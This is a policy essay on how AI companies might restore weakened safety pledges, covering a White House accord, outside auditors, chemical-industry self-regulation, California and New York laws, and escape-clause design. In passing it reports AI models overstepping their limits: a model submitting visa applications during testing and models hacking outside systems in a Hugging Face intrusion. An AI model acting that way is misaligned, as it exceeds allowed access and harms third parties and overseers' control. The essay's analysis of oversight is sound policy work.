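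The government's AI task force soon took a harder tone. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force responded with its first action, telling companies to report such incidents and warning that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

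Outside government, people disagreed mostly about whether self-regulation can work at all. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

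Karpf is more distrustful of Anthropic in particular. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He compares evaluators who depend on Anthropic for access, and who might hope to work there, to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

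It is unclear whether the earlier retreats caused this distrust. Karpf's prediction is consistent with having watched Anthropic rewrite its policy, but he has criticised technology executives for years, and his argument rests largely on commercial incentives, which would be the same if Anthropic had never changed the policy. He also observes that readers who already trust Amodei will see the essay as responsible leadership, while those who don't will see it as salesmanship.

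The AI Safety Index comes closer to direct evidence. Axios reports that its seven reviewers described the weakened pause pledges as "moving the goalposts" and thought these pledges had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers graded companies' policies but didn't measure how many people believed them. A good test of the wider public's trust would have asked the same people, before and after February 2026, how far they trusted company promises.

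The accord gives worried employees an internal team and a board committee to turn to, but no rule for when to stop. In 2023 Anthropic had at least named a trigger in advance, which staff could have cited to managers.

An internal team is useful only if executives listen to it. On the day the companies signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

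### What the companies had done by December

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the president's science advisers to report on the risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

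| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

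Setting dates two months after signing is an improvement, because outsiders can now tell when a company is late. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memo calling Anthropic a security risk, was at the meeting as one of the task force's vice chairs. So Anthropic and the Pentagon were still working together on safety while they fought in court.

Some of the wording is weak, though. In September the companies agreed to implement robust controls, but the December deadline is for a plan to build them. They need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, which is too strong because the accord is voluntary and no penalty has been announced.

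Anthropic has gone furthest on outside checking. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there, which may already satisfy the accord's third layer. This is the best example of a company carrying out one of the year's new promises, and Anthropic made that promise before the accord existed. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

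There is less evidence that the accord has delayed any model. OpenAI postponed Astra after the Hugging Face incident, but before the companies signed the accord. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could relieve some pressure from investors, but it doesn't commit the company to holding back a model.

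In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles. The ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI, but it is unclear whether they bind anyone. Companies can easily renew general promises like these after backing away from earlier commitments. The accord's deadlines will be a better test, although hiring an auditor by 31 December will prove little until the auditor finds a problem that a company doesn't want to fix.

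## What makes recovery faster?

The right remedy depends on why a commitment hasn't recovered. Outside checks help when people no longer believe a company. Laws and joint start dates help when companies are waiting for one another to act first. A well-designed escape clause can keep a temporary retreat from becoming permanent. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from outside AI.

### What happened when the chemical industry checked itself

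In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association expelled no members for falling short.

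King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in some models, but that difference was no longer significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so members could point to real progress even though non-members were doing at least as well.

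King and Lenox concluded that some companies had benefited from the programme's good name without doing the work. They contrasted the programme with the American nuclear industry's self-regulating body, which was backed by a government regulator. That body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle (2002). The industry's association later required independent certification of its members' management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

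Certification addressed the complaint that nobody was checking, but it is not evidence that members then cut pollution faster. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste never falls. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

### What AI auditors can check today

An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it ran its safety tests on time and fixed the flaws it knew about, and an evaluator with access to a model can run new tests. But those tests can miss a dangerous ability, and the auditor may never hear of a training run that the company hides.

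Companies also don't have to act on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without mentioning the report that revealed them, but outsiders can't give them credit for repairs they don't know about.

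Independence is another problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack. METR's conclusions may still be right, but a suspicious government would have more reason to believe an investigation that OpenAI hadn't subsidised.

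Two laws California passed in September 2026 could speed recovery. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, though companies don't have to use them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to appoint their auditors a year before California's certification deadline.

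Even with good auditors, researchers won't be able to repeat King and Lenox's test on AI companies. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because federal law made both publish their emissions. California will publish a yearly report on AI safety incidents from January 2027, but it will combine the figures and remove the companies' names. Readers won't be able to tell whether companies that sign safety promises have fewer incidents than those that don't.

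### Law in place of trust

A government doesn't have to judge a company's character if a court can make the company keep its promise. Three sets of rules now make safety frameworks more like legal duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
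| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Assess and reduce severe risks |
| Who decides what counts as too dangerous | The company | The company | The company, subject to review by the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

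SB 53 covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. It bans them from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless they made the statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that lies about its safety tests therefore risks a penalty as well as its reputation.

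New York modelled the final version of its AI safety law on California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature had already dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules, so New York could make its requirements stricter without passing another law.

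Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but they must obey the AI Act either way. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this in another way. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This requirement is closer to the old pause commitments than anything in SB 53, which requires a company to describe its thresholds but not to stop when a model crosses one.

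There had been little enforcement by late 2026. We know of no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for the most capable models, and New York's law was not yet in force. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. *Fortune* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute shows that a company's promise is hard to enforce when it is vaguely written.

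The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a different gap. California officials said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments to the law had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

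Companies may also respond to these laws by promising less, since a company that promises nothing difficult has little to violate. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with this concern. But its staff had been discussing a change since January 2025, eight months before the law passed, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change.

SB 53's fines are too small to have much effect on which safety promises companies make or keep. If a month's delay would cost a company $300 million, a $1 million fine is a third of one percent of that. A larger fine would give companies more reason to keep expensive promises, but also more reason not to make them. To hold companies to their promises without discouraging new ones, a law would need to set a minimum standard that a company couldn't escape by rewriting its framework.

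A legal minimum would also solve more of the coordination problem. Under SB 53, one company's framework may include a pause and another's may not, so a careful company still has to worry about falling behind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this lighter approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Both give reasonable arguments for starting with transparency, but neither shows that transparency alone will bring back a pledge to pause.

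### Escape clauses with a price

A law or pledge that allows no exceptions may collapse the first time it becomes very hard to keep. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models this problem for trade agreements. Two governments agree to keep their trade barriers low, but neither knows when a struggling industry will demand protection. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance. In the model, such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting.

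The price of using an escape clause determines whether it prevents breaches or encourages them. Suppose that suspending a safety pledge for a year gains a company 2 units when competition is mild and 12 when it is severe. Breaking the pledge brings the same gain, but the company loses 10 units from reduced cooperation. Without an escape clause, the company keeps the pledge under mild competition and breaks it under severe competition. The table shows what happens if the company can pay to suspend the pledge and later return to it.

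| Price of suspending | Mild competition (gain of 2) | Severe competition (gain of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends, for a net gain of 1 | Suspends, for a net gain of 11 |
| 5 | Keeps the pledge | Suspends, for a net gain of 7 |
| 11 | Keeps the pledge | Breaks the pledge, for a net gain of 2 |

A clause that lets the company suspend its pledge works only if the penalty for using it is between 2 and 10. In that range, the company suspends the pledge only when competition is severe, and it later returns. At 1, the company has reason to suspend whenever competition is at all inconvenient. At 11, the clause is useless because breaking the pledge carries a smaller penalty.

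A price also helps when nobody else can tell how much pressure a party is under. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyses this problem for governments. Any company can claim that competition is unbearable, but a company that is exaggerating will be less willing to pay 5 to act on the claim.

Most escape clauses in AI frameworks have not specified how much a company must do in return for using them, or provided for an outside judge. Anthropic, for example, would have decided for itself when its 2024 exception applied and how much to spend on lobbying in return. World trade rules are stricter. In March 2002 the United States used the escape clause in those rules to impose tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled that the US hadn't met the conditions, the EU prepared to retaliate, and the US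 lifted the tariffs in December 2003, well before they were due to expire.

Notice periods address a different harm, that of people relying on a promise after it has ended. For example, Washington gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, which left time to sign the Moscow Treaty first. SB 53 doesn't require advance notice, and a company has up to 30 days *after* changing its framework to publish the new version. However, a long notice period also gives rivals time to speed up, so a company worried about them may want a short one.

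If a suspended commitment returns automatically, restoring it requires no new decision. A company might be allowed to suspend its pause commitment for six months, after which the commitment would return unless the board voted again to suspend it and published its reasons. Inaction would then favor the pledge's supporters, as it favored opponents of America's cyber information-sharing law once that law expired.

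The Iran nuclear deal made penalties return automatically. If a member complained that Iran was violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. But Russia and China refused to recognise them. A company's board could likewise undermine the automatic return of a safety commitment by repeatedly voting to suspend it.

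### Small steps or a joint start?

When two sides distrust each other too much to sign an agreement, one of them can take the first step alone. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this during the Cold War arms race, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

1. One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond.
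2. It carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a way the other side can check.
3. If the other side responds, the next concession is larger.
4. If the other side takes advantage, the first side retaliates only as much as it needs to, and then tries again.

In Osgood's method, each concession must be small enough that the side making it could still defend itself if the other side did nothing. The method therefore risks less than a large gesture, and it gives the other side evidence from actions when it no longer trusts words.

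Laboratory experiments mostly support the method. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review found that people cooperated more with an opponent who announced conciliatory moves and then made them, even after a period of conflict. Gradual steps also help groups cooperate. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues had groups play a game that paid off only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose slowly cooperated more at high stakes than groups whose requirement started high or jumped to that level after a few rounds. These experiments, like most on trust, involved small sums and no outside rivals.

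Unilateral first steps have a mixed record in diplomacy. They can show that one side is serious, but they can't make the other side want the same thing. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, including those on ships, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. A treaty would have taken longer, but these pledges came without inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Gorbachev had less success when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

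Small steps also reduce the cost of going first. In the coordination model, a company that is alone in restoring its testing pledge, at a cost of 5, loses 3 a year. If it could restore a tenth of the pledge, for example by testing for one of ten dangers, it might lose only 0.3 a year while it waited for rivals to respond. It also wouldn't need an agreement with competitors that might break antitrust law.

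A joint start is better than small steps when companies already believe each other and are only afraid of moving alone, or when the promise can't be divided. It is also faster, since ten steps at one per quarter would take two and a half years. By then, the technology might be too far ahead of safety research for a joint slowdown to work, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies that distrust each other but have little time could take two or three small steps and then set a joint date for the rest.

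### How a company could restore a pause commitment

Suppose a company withdrew its pause commitment a year ago and now wants governments to believe a new one. As in the earlier example, a government is 60% confident that the company is reliable and won't rely on the new commitment until it is at least 80% confident. Many of the company's safety staff have left, and none of its four main rivals has a pause commitment.

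A company that has broken a safety commitment should start by rebuilding its safety team, because another failure caused by a lack of staff would look the same from outside as another broken promise. An auditor could check the company's claims about the team against payroll and computing records. Rebuilding the team won't persuade anyone that the company is willing to pause, but without the team, the company might not know when it should.

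It could then announce four dated promises that go beyond what the law requires. For example, it might hold back its next model for 30 days while outside evaluators test it, or publish a response to every serious problem they find. One promise could be a pause drill, in which the evaluators choose a week when the company must stop a real training run. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider could confirm that the run had stopped. On the earlier assumptions, keeping all four promises would raise the government's confidence to 84%. At one promise per quarter, that would take a year. Reaching 84% would take longer if the promises were so easy that an unreliable company would keep them too.

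Next, the company could restore the pause for a single danger, such as help with making biological weapons. An outside evaluator would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The company would give six months' notice of any change. If it suspended the pause, it would lose a large deposit, and the pause would resume automatically after six months. The experiments on penalties suggest that the deposit would build more trust if the company volunteered it. Putting the pause in its published framework would also make it enforceable in California.

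So far the company has acted alone, and it can't extend the pause to every danger while its rivals keep going. It could offer to extend it on a fixed date if at least two of the four join. In the coordination model, that was enough to sustain the pledge. A government or standards body could collect the signatures, check that the agreement is legal and give evaluators the same access to each company.

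| Step | Obstacle it addresses | Outsiders who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the safety team | Lost capacity | An auditor with access to payroll and computing records |
| Keep four costly promises, including a pause drill | Belief | Evaluators inside the company, and its cloud provider |
| Restore the pause for one danger | Belief | The evaluator who judges the threshold, and California's attorney general |
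| Extend the pause together with at least two rivals | Coordination | A government or standards body with access to every signatory |

The company gives up far less in a week-long drill than it would by stopping for months with a rival close behind, so even a perfect record on the four promises wouldn't prove that it would go through with a real pause. Until a model crosses the threshold, the government should rely less on that record than on the evaluator's independence and the size of the deposit.
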